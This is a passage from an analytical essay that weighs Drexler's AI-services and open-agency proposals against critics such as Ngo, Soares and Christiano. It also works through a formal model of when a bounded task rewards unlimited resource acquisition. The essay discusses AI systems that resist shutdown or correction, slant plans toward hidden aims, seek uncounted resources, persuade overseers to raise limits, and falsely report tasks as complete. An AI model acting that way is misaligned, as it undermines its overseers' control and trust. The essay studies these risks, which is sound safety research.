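The open agency model also replaced services with roles. In Drexler's 2019 account, a service was usually a separate product that developers had trained for its purpose. In an open agency, a general AI model can take any role, so Drexler's proposal no longer depended on having many specialised systems. This change made it harder to use some of the outside constraints he listed in 2019, which include limiting the information a system learns from, limiting its size and training it on a narrow curriculum. A general model assigned to check invoices has already learned about many other things, and the organisation has to keep that knowledge from causing trouble, whereas the training of a 2019 service could have left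 it out.

The two models also make different kinds of claim. A section of Drexler's 2019 report says that the services model both describes the future of AI and recommends one. He argues that developers already work this way and should continue because it suits safety. He calls this overlap fortunate, because developers adopt safety measures more readily when the measures don't slow them down.

The open agency model is mainly a recommendation. Drexler opens the 2023 post by arguing that open agencies are the appropriate way to apply future AI to consequential tasks. That recommendation could be sound even if the 2019 forecast was wrong, but it would be harder to put into practice, because developers would not drift towards open agencies and people would have to choose them deliberately.

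### One model, many services

The clearest forecast in the 2019 report is about specialisation. "Generality is a challenge, not a default," Drexler wrote, and he expected diminishing returns from trying to make one system cover the full range of human knowledge. He found it hard to imagine what generalisation on that scale could mean.

Drexler had put the point more vividly in London, where he asked his listeners to suppose that one system had to learn organic chemistry, ancient Greek and how to control tennis-playing robots. He wondered what single score anyone could train it on, and why anyone would think of this as one task. A few months later OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Predicting text turned out to be a single objective that teaches a model a good deal of both chemistry and Greek, though not how to control tennis-playing robots.

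Drexler's 2019 report came close to predicting general-purpose language models. It argues that a translation system could improve by learning about history, psychology and engineering from huge collections of text. But Drexler presented this broad knowledge as a way to improve translation, and he did not expect the same system to write code and answer medical questions.

In the 2023 review, Drexler acknowledges that he "had envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services." He then lists seven services that a single general technology now provides, including translation, conversation, medical question answering, code writing and internet search. He concludes that his abstract model still fits reality quite well, even though the technology had diverged far from anything he had anticipated.

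Drexler makes two concessions that weaken his original case. In 2019 he argued that a general agent would be more complex to build than a set of services, because its makers would have to pack every capability into one autonomous system. In the review, he accepts that language models show how one system can have broad abilities, and that this undercuts the argument "significantly (but not decisively)". He also accepts that general agents may be easier to achieve than he had thought. He still sees less value in them than in services, but he thinks people will probably develop them.

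The review is mixed on safety. Drexler was encouraged that language models had acquired broad knowledge of the world with little or no learning through action, because he worried about systems that learn general skills through extensive reinforcement learning, in which training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. But he repeated his warning that language models can act out dangerous characters, and called this part of the update far from reassuring.

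Drexler defends the services model by arguing that generality makes specialisation easier. Developers can turn one general model into many specialists through further training on a subject, reinforcement learning or just a prompt, and the specialists are cheaper and more reliable at their tasks. This is a reasonable description of how companies use language models, but it shifts the forecast from how people would build models to how they use them.

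For several sections, Drexler's review concludes only that developments since 2019 have been consistent with his picture, which is an easy test to pass. Most of those developments would also be consistent with general agents arriving a few years later. Drexler and a critic who expected such agents would both have expected a pool of services to come first, so the existence of services in 2023 could not show which of them was right.

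### Ngo's dilemma and the foundation model update

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo agreed that AI services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system superhuman at nearly all of them, but he disagreed with Drexler about what would come next. His main objection was that a very powerful service is hard to make safe on its own, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

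Ngo used his own essay as an example. While writing it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's views, which he had formed from conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote. He couldn't see how to divide that job between a service that understands ideas and a service that writes essays. He allowed that advanced AI might have parts, but thought that requiring people to specify the parts, or even to understand how they connect, would make a system uncompetitive, because learned structures already beat the ones researchers designed by hand. He added that if any useful computation counted as a service, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service too.

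Ngo also expected that services would need many of the same abilities, so it would be more efficient to combine them in one system that learns new tasks quickly, as people do. This has proved the most accurate of the 2019 predictions about generality. Translating, summarising and programming share abilities, and language models combine them. Ngo was less accurate in thinking that training agents in simulated worlds was a likely path to general intelligence, since the first widely useful general models learned mainly from text.

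He concluded that the services model would probably describe the early steps towards general AI better than the later period that worried him most. He valued it more as a research agenda, a reason to study systems with modular and limited parts, than as a forecast. Drexler's later work fits this judgment rather well, since its emphasis moved from what developers would build to how people could organise it.

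*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, published online in 2023, is more sympathetic. It excuses the report's main omission because the report came out only months after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use, had become popular for language models. The post credits Drexler with expecting deep learning to continue and with expecting millions of AIs where others imagined one huge unified system. It concludes that the core of the services model may be right but needs an update for foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many purposes.

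The update concerns who controls the technology. Training a leading foundation model costs so much that only a few firms can afford it, and *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* estimates that a firm a hundred times behind the leader has effectively no market share. The services may be diverse, but they all depend on a handful of suppliers. The post says this is compatible with the services model, and Drexler had allowed for strong centralisation in 2019. But it affects an open agency, because a client who wants several independent proposers may have only a few families of models to choose from.

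A commenter disputed the credit for "millions of AIs". The commenter argued that everyone had expected AI systems to be copied, and that copies of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, share the same knowledge and mostly the same values. On that basis, the commenter counted only a handful of AIs and saw a trend towards a single agent. The reply was that GPT-4 did not coordinate with its copies to pursue long-term goals, and that its values varied somewhat with the prompt, so it was still a bounded service of the kind Drexler had described.

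Both sides had a point, because they were counting for different purposes. A thousand copies of one model can divide a large job like a thousand workers, but they may be closer to one worker at catching mistakes, since they probably share blind spots. The argument that GPT-4 was only a service relied on what the product did in 2023, which its makers could change by connecting it to tools and letting it run for longer. In his own review, Drexler similarly predicts that the most versatile services will interpret what people want, coordinate other models and come to work much like general agents, although he thinks their construction will make them easier to monitor and correct.

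### Does the trend bear Drexler out?

*Framework for a Hypercapable World* (January 2026) gathers two years of Drexler's essays into one argument. Drexler had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, identify and summarise the core of the series, then steered and edited the result. It begins with the claim that "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity." On this view, developers are building a growing capacity to design, produce and deploy complex systems, which Drexler calls implementation capacity. Because models run as many copies in thousands of different roles, he describes the state of the art as a pool of resources rather than a creature.

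The open agency model keeps older ideas from the services model, including that a frozen model can work without learning and that AI can progress without self-improvement. Drexler now supports them by contrasting evolution with engineering. Animals had to survive to leave descendants, so self-preservation shaped them from the start. Developers select models for how well they perform tasks, and a model's own survival is not part of the training objective. Drexler accepts that instrumental convergence holds for systems that persistently pursue unlimited goals, but he argues that capable AI need not have such goals, because its goals depend on how people design it and what tasks they set.

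The slogan that intelligence is a resource is less helpful than this argument, because it doesn't settle whether a particular running AI system has aims that matter. Labour is a resource too, and it comes from workers who have aims of their own. Drexler allows that developers may build unified entities with goals. He also says that today's models learn goal-directed behaviour partly from reinforcement learning on tasks, though in 2023 he was relieved that general knowledge needed so little of that kind of training.

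Drexler then claims that AI development has moved towards the model he described. He writes that compound systems, which combine several components, have become dominant, and that orchestration, the coordination of models and tools, has become central. He adds that so-called agentic workflows organise work on tasks and do not pursue goals autonomously.

His evidence for this is thin. Apart from his own essays, he cites only a February 2024 statement by Berkeley AI Research that the best results increasingly came from compound systems and not only from single models. That statement was almost two years old when he used it, and "increasingly" is weaker than "dominant". It is also about which systems performed best, so it can't support a claim about whether they pursue goals.

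Even if compound systems are dominant, that would only partly support the 2019 forecast. Drexler predicted that broad systems would coordinate narrower ones. A system that sends one question to a search engine, another to a calculator and a third to a second copy of the same language model coordinates components, but its main component is as general as any system he thought unlikely in 2019. His prediction about coordination has been more accurate than his prediction about specialisation.

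It would support the open agency model even less, because a compound system can also come close to being a unitary agent. A model that directed the foundation's drug programme for all eight years would do so. Ngo described the danger in 2019, in questions about the overseer, the service that combines all the others. To carry out complex plans, the overseer would need broad knowledge of the world and very long assignments, and if it had a goal, it could use the other services to pursue it. He guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer from limited services too, and that the two of them would then disagree about how competitive such an overseer could be.

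Drexler presents the 2026 essay as a guide to options. "Predictions and odds are for spectators; participants weigh options," he writes. A guide to options doesn't need the trend to be on his side, but he claims that it is. To check that claim, one would have to look at how companies run their compound systems, not just count the components. The relevant facts are whether a person or an independent system sees the plan before work starts, how long the coordinating model runs, and whether anyone else can stop it.

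## Can an AI plan well without pursuing goals of its own?

An open agency needs proposers that work hard on somebody else's goal and have no stake in the result. If the models that wrote the foundation's twelve plans had aims of their own, they could slant all twelve, and the board would choose among options that suited the models. Drexler thinks that AI can plan without such aims, and that ordinary AI development tends to produce such systems. His critics mostly accept that a chatbot can write a plan without caring what happens to it, but they doubt that this will stay true of systems that can complete long, difficult tasks.

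### Plans as outputs

Drexler starts from the fact that users discard most of what a generative model produces. In his later essays he calls such a model's plans "information artifacts, not commitments". A model that proposes an inhaled drug will propose an antibody five minutes later and list the faults of both if asked, which might be harder for a scientist who had spent a year on the inhaled drug.

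This describes the behaviour of proposers well, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Drexler needs. Variety among a model's plans suggests that it isn't attached to any one of them, but it could still have a preference that runs through them all. Suppose one of the foundation's four models always builds its plans around software sold by the company that trained it. Its three plans would differ in the ways the board was looking at but share the same slant. The board could notice the slant because the other nine plans lack it, which is a good reason to use models from several developers.

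Drexler distinguishes representing a goal from being organised around one. A novelist can work out how a murderer would hide a body without wanting to hide one. Drexler says that AI systems represent goals, reason about them and behave in goal-directed ways, sometimes in ways that aim at survival, because they have learned these patterns from data. An animal's need to survive and reproduce, by contrast, organises everything it does. He describes current AI as having "responsive agency", meaning that it applies intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role.

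Drexler makes the same point more generally in a forum comment collected in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*. He uses "intelligence" to mean a property like skill at prediction, and says the range of intelligent systems is far wider than the range of minds. In another comment he suggests prompting a model that isn't an agent to simulate many short-lived agents, each for a particular purpose.

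It is hard to tell from outside whether a system has a goal of its own or is only working on an assigned task, because it may act the same way in both cases until someone changes the goal. If the foundation tells its model to drop the inhaled drug and plan a diagnostic test, a system that treated the drug as a task plans the test, while one that had made the drug its own goal finds reasons to keep it. Even this experiment can mislead, since Bostrom's pi calculator would also comply for as long as complying served its own goal.

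### What training selects

Drexler gave the fullest version of his case in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (November 2025). The paper builds on the contrast he also draws elsewhere between evolution and engineering, adding detail about what developers select. Developers choose numerical parameters, network designs, training procedures and data, and at each level they keep what performs well on tasks, whether or not the individual system survives.

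AI development differs from biological evolution in other ways too. An organism that dies young contributes nothing to later generations, but a half-trained network that performs badly still contributes to the final system, because training improves it step by step. Laboratories can also copy each other's published designs, whereas birds could not pass their wings on to bats. Drexler accepts that long tasks will need lasting knowledge and skills, which copies of a model can pool, but he denies that such tasks need a lasting self that wants to preserve itself.

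He compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals. Dairy cattle give far more milk than their wild ancestors did and depend on people for care. He therefore expects AI to become very good at pleasing people, and he worries about the results. Social media feeds already do harm by holding people's attention, as their makers designed them to.

A footnote lists ways in which AI systems could come to behave like self-preserving agents anyway. Developers might train them by reinforcement learning as they act in an environment, or design them to keep a goal over time. The systems might copy human behaviour from their training data, and companies seeking profit might push them the same way. Drexler calls the result "contingent agency" and thinks people can deal with it by changing the training, the design or the rules, which would be much harder if the drive were fundamental to the system.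 On reinforcement learning, he points out that someone outside the system chooses the reward, and that a reward changes the system's parameters instead of adding to a total it accumulates. Training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often, or at all.

In January 2026 he revised the essay and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. The new version lists things he does not claim. He agrees that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways. The new title fits the argument better, since the old one implied more than he defended in the text.

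Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks AI systems are selected for survival. According to *The Selfish Machine*, a forum essay, he argues that corporations and militaries compete through their AI systems, and that this competition already subjects those systems to natural selection. The systems that spread would then have the drives for self-preservation and dominance that evolved creatures have. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich disagree with him in a paper with the same main title. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, blames part of the confusion on the word "goal". He writes that an animal's goals are drives that hold in every context and belong to a self, while a digital system's goals are narrow targets that depend on context. He adds that a language model will do nothing indefinitely if nobody asks it anything.

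Boudry's picture fits a chatbot that waits for a question, but it fits an agent doing a day's work for a company less well, because a person prompts the agent only at the start and the agent then prompts itself.

The selection argument also has a gap unrelated to competition. Bostrom's pi calculator has no survival instinct, but it avoids shutdown because shutdown would interfere with its goal. Drexler knows this, and he objects that many writers forget that it applies only to systems that act on final goals, not to those that merely reason about them. So whether training selects for survival matters less than whether training on tasks can produce a system that acts on goals.

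Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* describes training as selection among cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI that influence its actions. These patterns are a more useful unit for thinking about this question than the whole system. A robot might have a pattern that makes it grab trash whenever trash appears near the centre of its view. A pattern gains influence when it does more to determine the AI's actions, across more contexts. If trainers reward the robot for collecting trash, they could strengthen the grabbing pattern, or one that makes the robot look for trash everywhere, or one that makes it do whatever the trainers will score highly. All of these might do well in training. Drexler is right that the objective doesn't include the robot's own persistence, but training could still produce a lasting aim if having one helps the robot get a high score.

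Drexler says that his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerously autonomous, while he only has to show that some path leads to capable systems that people can steer. This is logically correct, but it is less help to a foundation that has to choose a proposer, because the foundation needs to know about the models that companies actually sell.

### Soares and Christiano on wanting

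The best-known case against planning without goals is Nate Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares was answering people who said that language models had turned out not to want much, and who asked when those who had predicted goal-seeking agents would change their minds. He replied that the AI of the time was also poor at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and he thought the two facts were more or less the same.

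Soares uses "wanting" to mean that an AI brings an outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. He borrows an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Long tasks call for this behaviour because unexpected problems keep arising, and a system that succeeds has to notice what went wrong, find a way round it and return to its target. Soares also warns that training a system to achieve X may make it this persistent without making X the goal it pursues. A model trained on successful drug programmes, for example, could become very good at overcoming obstacles to reach something that merely tended to accompany success. He described the post as vague and apologised for it.

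Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments. He thought it unclear whether a system that is good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" wants X, or anything else, in the sense that matters for AI risk. One test is to ask it the same question about Y. If it answers just as well, it has a general skill at working out which actions lead to which results, and the goal comes from the question. The foundation could ask one model for the best way to slow the scarring of lungs and then for the cheapest way to shut the programme down, and get good answers to both.

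Christiano thought that Soares was using "want" in two senses. In the first, a model wants X if, when prompted to get X, it suggests good strategies and adapts them to obstacles. People can change what a model wants in this sense by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk depend on the second sense, in which the model has an aim that people cannot control or test for. Another commenter defended Soares by arguing that wanting is a matter of degree, so a prompted language model in a loop wants things to some extent, and whether people can see and redirect those wants is a separate question. But the commenter agreed that a system that wants whatever its prompt tells it to want would be very safe.

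Much of the disagreement was therefore about the meaning of a word. The remaining question was whether an AI able to finish long tasks would also have aims that persist when its prompt changes, and Christiano saw no compelling argument that it would. But his position was still awkward for Drexler, because Christiano expected a system that earns high reward in many different contexts to be particularly likely to want reward, or something that reliably comes with it. He expected this tendency to grow as models become more competent, but didn't think the length of the task had much to do with it.

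One commenter pointed out that a chess program makes excellent long-term plans but will do nothing to stop an opponent from turning the board over, because it has no model of the world outside the game. Soares had already mentioned chess as a partial exception, because a program that wins whatever its opponent does is steering towards checkmate. Both descriptions are accurate, since the program steers towards a goal only within the game. Drexler's proposal amounts to giving every AI system a similarly bounded task, but the limits of a drug programme are less clear than those of a chess game.

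Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on a computer science blog, the third chapter makes a subtle argument that an AI has no desires of its own but people can still reason about it as though it did. This argument uses "wanting" in nearly the same behavioural sense as the 2023 post, so Christiano's objection applies to it too.

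### Asking again

Soares makes another argument that bears more directly on how an open agency works. He claims that nobody can write a full plan for a difficult task in advance, because the plan would be too big. If a planner had to specify a series of ten laboratory experiments, each with three possible results and a different next step for each result, a complete plan would have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, endings. Some results would also force the researchers to rethink their theory, and the planner would have to do that rethinking in advance for every such result, including those that never occur.

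Even chess is too complicated for a program to print its moves before the game starts, so it has to run again after each of its opponent's moves. Soares sees a reasoner as a way to compress a plan, since "do some science and digest the actual results" is far shorter than a list of every contingency.

He concludes that an AI which only answers questions can respond to a really hard problem in four ways. It can report that it found no plan, or that it ran out of time and memory, and in either case it is useless. It can give a plan that includes running a reasoner on the spot, in which case people need to align that reasoner. Or it can ask for a stream of observations and return one small action at a time. Possibly nobody would understand these actions, and the danger would then be in the question-answering system itself.

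Commenters replied that people can ask the system again when new results arrive, and it isn't obvious why asking many times should create a goal that asking once did not. One of them suggested training an AI for a six-month task by having a person review an hour of its work at a time and rate how promising the actions seem for the final objective. The system might then come to aim at a good rating for the hour, which is a less dangerous goal than the six-month result. The commenter accepted that it might also do the job less well.

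Another exchange was about companies, which achieve long-term goals through people who may not share them. A sceptic answered that companies still depend on people wanting things, since employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy their own. The reply was that these wants need not concern the long run, and that the time horizon of a want matters a great deal for how dangerous it is.

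When the trial fails, the foundation asks for a new plan. This works for the programme as a whole, where months pass between decisions and the board can understand the options. It works less well within a task. The chemistry system gets unexpected results every day, and convening four critics each time a reaction gives the wrong product would be impractical, so here a reasoner does run in real time, as Soares says it must. An open agency needs such reasoners, though it can limit how long each one runs and what it can access.

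### Longer tasks since 2023

If Soares is right, behaviour that looks like wanting should have grown as AI got better at long tasks, but it is much harder to measure whether a model has acquired an aim than whether it can finish a long task. Commenters on his post asked for predictions that could prove him wrong, and one gave a 70 per cent chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that judges preferred, at least half the time, to a novel picked at random from an American bookshop. The commenter was 85 per cent confident that, if this happened, a model without general goals could do it. Somebody pointed out that no one had defined how "tool-like" such a model had to be, though that was what people disagreed about.

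AI systems can now complete much longer tasks than they could in 2023. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for its GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, more than 250 times the figure for GPT-4. METR warns that its tasks can't give reliable values above 16 hours. Between these estimates, in March 2026, it corrected its method, which lowered recent figures by up to a fifth. That correction is small compared with the overall increase.

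A 50% chance of success is a low standard for a drug programme. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, also describes disputes over whether tasks count as the same across generations of models and whether time on a benchmark carries over to messier work. Still, Soares's premise that AI is bad at long tasks is mostly no longer true, which removes the simplest explanation of why the AI of 2023 seemed to want so little.

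Developers' methods have changed as well. The limited role of reinforcement learning had reassured Drexler in 2023. By 2026, according to *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), it was widely used to improve language models on complex tasks. The paper also explains why reinforcement learning remains difficult on long tasks. If an agent fails after two hundred steps, the single score at the end does not show which steps were to blame. The paper's method compares an agent's actions with those that look sensible in hindsight, grouping together steps with similar intentions.

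Studies of how agents behave on long tasks mostly describe too little persistence. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to collect a set number of distinct items from software repositories, and an external program checked each item. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, and Codex CLI, running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, completed many of the tasks that called for 50 items. With 100 items, they succeeded in only three of nine attempts in each condition. The test was designed to catch failures such as submitting the same item twice and announcing that the work was complete when it wasn't. Models released since then may do better.

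*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar weakness in agents that use websites. They lose track of the final goal as new information comes in, and this is harder to fix with reinforcement learning when the reward comes only at the end. The paper proposes breaking the task into subgoals, which raised the success rate of models such as Google's Gemini by about ten percentage points on a set of web tasks. It also describes a training method that rewards agents for reaching milestones.

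These results count against the view that today's agents pursue goals relentlessly. An agent that forgets what it is collecting after 70 items is very unlike Bostrom's pi calculator. But the results also show that researchers want agents that keep working towards a target until an outside check confirms success and that recover when something unexpected happens, which is the behaviour Soares called wanting. His critics can fairly answer that all these targets come from the user. Christiano's objection depends on whether an agent carries an aim of its own from one assignment to the next, or keeps pursuing a target after the user has withdrawn it, and neither study tests this.

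*The Horizon Gap* may offer some support for Drexler's model. It distinguishes the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can attend to at once, and the information a system keeps between sessions, all of which can vary independently. Ordinary software can help a model with a short context complete a long task by summarising the work so far. According to the survey, success on long tasks depends on the whole pipeline and not on any single component. A company could then complete a sixteen-hour task with a model that never holds more than a small part of it, and the goal would be stored in a file that people can read and edit. This makes it plausible to use components without goals of their own on tasks of a length that seemed unrealistic in 2023. It remains an open question how far training on such tasks leads the model to develop goals.

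### Does the problem move into one component?

Soares criticized the services model in July 2022, before he wrote about wanting, in a review of alignment proposals written as short imaginary dialogues. An "Imaginary Eric" suggests splitting AI into separate services, each useful for part of some large challenge and none with goals about the future. Soares answers with a dilemma much like the one Ngo had posed in 2019. Either the division loses the core of intelligence and the services are too weak to matter, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to bring the whole alignment problem with it, "hard parts and all". He thought the plan avoided the central problem without solving it.

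The passage is better known from a thread under davidad's December 2022 post, where it is easy to mistake who wrote what. Asked about Soares's likely objections, davidad quoted the passage and labelled it a reply to Eric Drexler. Soares had written it as a reply to an imagined Eric, and had warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of the proposals. davidad then answered the objection himself. As a joke, he also posted a paragraph of warm praise that GPT-3.5 had produced when he prompted it with Soares's criticisms of related ideas. Drexler replied to the original objection but attributed it to "GTP-Nate", so he either thought a chatbot had written it or was continuing the joke.

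davidad accepted that one component would be highly capable. His architecture has separate steps for modelling the world, planning and acting, and he expected the planning step to be the one that gets "enough AGI". His scheme's formal verification would keep that step under control. He also didn't mind the charge of going round the central problem, if the problem was to build a system to which humanity could happily defer forever. He was offering a compromise for a world that might be short of time.

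A commenter thought the central problem was to get a system that gains understanding people lack and uses it to do something impressive in the world, without killing them. davidad replied that the modelling step would mostly consolidate science that people already have, and that the engineering in the planning step would need faster-than-human ingenuity. The discussion included a warning about "shell games", in which the source of an AI's large effects on the world always turns out to be in some other part of the proposal. davidad's scheme at least places that source in the planning step. His answer doesn't carry over to the open agency model, because Drexler has no formal model of the world to check plans against and relies on critics and people instead.

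Drexler replied that the objection had confused two of his ideas. It was aimed at the services model, but he had been defending a separate argument, that people can prevent superintelligent systems from colluding. That argument does not assume that the systems are limited in intelligence, and neither does the open agency model, in which an arbitrarily capable model may fill any role. So he avoids the half of the dilemma about weak services and accepts that a component may be very powerful. His reply does not explain why that power would not bring the alignment problem with it. For that he needs the premise that a model can be very capable and still have no aims that outlast the request. Where that premise fails, the rest of the organisation has to catch what the component does wrong.

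Soares would not be reassured by a proposer that behaves well today, because he expects what he calls a sharp left turn, when a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment fails to keep up. If he is right, years of harmless plans are little evidence that the next model will be safe. His dilemma is less forceful if abilities improve steadily, because people would have a chance to notice a proposer developing preferences while it was still weak enough to replace.

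Soares also objected on timing. Rob Bensinger, who helped to edit the 2022 post, asked him about another of Drexler's ideas, a language expressive enough for AI components to cooperate usefully but not enough to make them dangerous. Soares replied that undivided systems would end the world before people working with divided ones could save it. When another critic asked Drexler what weak AI systems could do to stop stronger ones six months later, Drexler called it the key question. He answered that systems with limited time and resources can still excel at engineering design, strategic planning and testing defences against simulated attacks, and he recommended using them for that work.

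### Scientist AI and decomposed agency

Two proposals from other researchers also try to keep intelligence and remove the agent. They put the separation in different places.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues treat agency as a combination of intelligence, the means to act on the world and the pursuit of goals. Their alternative, Scientist AI, would keep the intelligence and as little as possible of the other two. One part would generate theories that might explain what people have observed. Another would answer questions by estimating probabilities from those theories, and would report how uncertain it is.

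A language model learns to continue text as a person would, so it picks up the purposes of the people who wrote the text. A Scientist AI would instead treat a sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it and look for the best explanation, which might be that the sentence is true or that the writer was selling something. Bengio and his colleagues want to change the training so that the system doesn't pick up human goals. Drexler also recognises that models copy these goals, but he would use language models much as they are and manage the risk through the roles he gives them.

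They also propose using the system as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and the action would go ahead only if the estimate was below a set limit. In the foundation's programme, this would make it a critic. It could also become part of a planner if someone repeatedly asked which action was most likely to slow the disease and carried out the answer. In terms of Christiano's distinction, the combined system would pursue a goal, but the goal would be in the questions, where people could change it.

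*Decomposing Agency* (2024), by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas, takes a more abstract approach, dividing agency into goals, awareness of the situation, the capacity to plan and the capacity to carry plans out. It treats an agent that has all four as one special case among many possible arrangements, though it is natural to imagine AI agents this way because people have all four. The foundation fits this scheme quite well, with goals in the board, awareness in the monitors, planning in the proposers and implementation in the laboratory systems.

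| | Open agency | Scientist AI | Decomposed agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of goals | People, through prompts | People, through questions | Any part of the system that holds them, including people |
| Role of AI in planning | Writes and criticises plans | Estimates what a plan would lead to | One capacity that designers can separate from the rest |
| Protection against hidden aims | Several models and separate roles | Training that gives the model no reason to have them | None in particular, since it is a way of describing designs |

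Of the three, only Scientist AI tries to guarantee that the underlying intelligence has no goals, which makes it the most ambitious and the hardest to substitute for models already on sale. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas show that the parts of agency can be separated in principle, but a classification of designs can't show how well the separated versions perform. Drexler's proposal is the easiest to adopt, because the foundation could start now with models from four companies. But those companies compete to make their models better at finishing long tasks, so the foundation's proposers would have whatever aims that training had given them.

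## Do bounded tasks and revisable plans prevent power-seeking and resistance to correction?

Drexler argues that the kind of work a model is given can provide further protection, whatever aims training leaves in it. A chemistry system that has until June and $3 million to make forty compounds has no use for resources that would arrive after June. If the plan already provides for people to change it, a change is part of carrying out the plan, so no system has a reason to resist it. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler writes without qualification that bounded tasks do not give rise to the subgoals that instrumental convergence predicts, and that "the corrigibility problem doesn't arise when plans include plans for revising plans."

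Both claims are meant to hold even for a highly capable system that optimizes hard for its task. So it makes sense to test them on a system whose only goal is a high score, even though Drexler doubts that ordinary training produces such systems.

### Goals that end

Drexler's 2019 report gives the fullest version of the argument, using Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to limit his instrumental convergence thesis. If more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal, then a very intelligent system can have the goal of translating one sentence. Google's translation software has no goal beyond translating the sentence it receives, and would have none however much intelligence went into the translation. Protecting itself from deletion next year would not improve the translation and would waste resources.

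Bostrom claimed only that a wide range of goals leads to the same subgoals, and he was discussing agents whose final goals concern the future. Drexler treats this focus on the future as the key condition and concludes that the subgoals follow only from goals of indefinite scope and duration. He lists the tasks involved in providing an AI service, such as asking users what they need, configuring a system, supplying its resources, monitoring its quality and upgrading it, each of which has a natural end. He finds it difficult to name a human goal that would be easier to reach other than through such tasks, unless the goal is explicitly to optimise the world.

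An example from the same part of the report complicates this conclusion. In a conversation around 1990, Minsky pointed out to Drexler that a narrow goal, such as playing the best possible game of chess, can lead to an enormous subgoal, such as converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. A game of chess is small in scope and ends within a few hours, but "best possible" sets no limit on effort, because more computing power might always find a slightly better move. In tournaments, the organisers set a limit with a clock and a ban on outside help.

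A small task can therefore still reward unlimited effort. Whether it does depends on what the system loses by trying harder.

### What a price does

Suppose a task is worth *V* points if it succeeds. The system can spend *r* units of resources on it, and its chance of success is 1 − e^(−*kr*). That chance starts at zero, rises quickly and then flattens out as it approaches certainty, and the constant *k* determines how quickly. Each unit costs *c* points, so the expected score is

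*V*(1 − e^(−*kr*)) − *cr*

One more unit adds about *Vk*e^(−*kr*) points and costs *c*. The system does best if it spends until these are equal, which happens at

*r* = ln(*Vk*/*c*) / *k*

With *V* = 100, *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 1, the best amount is about 23 units, which gives a 90 per cent chance of success. A twenty-fourth unit would add slightly less than the one point deducted for taking it. Even if a thousand more units were available, taking them would lower the system's score.

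If each unit takes 0.01 points off the score, the best amount rises to about 69 units and the chance of success to 99.9 per cent. If units take nothing off, there is no best amount, because every extra unit makes success a little more likely. The task is still worth at most 100 points and ends on the same day, but it now rewards the system for gathering as much as it can.

This calculation shows precisely the difference between power being useful for many goals and agents actually pursuing it, a distinction that *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* takes from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. Extra resources always help with the task, so they are useful even for this small goal, but whether the system pursues them depends on what it must give up to get them.

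The price does not have to be accurate, which helps Drexler, since nobody could work out the exact cost of everything a system might use. Setting it a hundred times too low only triples the amount the system uses. But this result depends on how quickly the chance of success approaches certainty. If the chance were *r*/(*r* + 4), it would do so much more slowly, and the best amount to use would be √(4*V*/*c*) − 4.

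| Price per unit | Best spending if the chance of success flattens quickly | Best spending if it flattens slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 units | 16 units |
| 0.01 | 69 units | 196 units |
| 0.000001 | 161 units | 19,996 units |
| 0 | No limit | No limit |

Hard research probably looks more like the last column, since extra effort may keep improving the results for a long time. People would also most want very capable AI for this kind of work, so a price that is much too low could matter a great deal.

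A fixed budget works differently from a penalty on each unit of resources used. Suppose the chemistry system faces no penalty but may use only 20 units. It will use all of them, for an 86 per cent chance of success, and a twenty-first unit would add another 1.3 percentage points. The system would therefore gain from persuading someone to raise the limit, or from finding resources that nobody counts. With a penalty equal to one percentage point per unit, it would have no reason to want more than 23 units. A budget has to rely on enforcement. The 2023 post mentions time and budget constraints but does not distinguish budgets from penalties.

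Short deadlines help by making it less worthwhile for a system to gain resources before starting a task. Suppose a system could spend three days gaining access to more computers, which would then double its speed. On a four-day task, it would have one day left and do two days' worth of work, so it would do better to start straight away. On a thirty-day task, it would do 54 days' worth. It would get more done by gaining access first on any task longer than six days. Drexler's preference for small steps is therefore sensible, since an executor with a week's work has much less to gain this way than one with eight years of it. But if a more capable system could gain the same access in three hours, it would get more done by doing so on any task longer than six hours, so the same deadline protects people less as AI improves.

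### Resources and harms without a price

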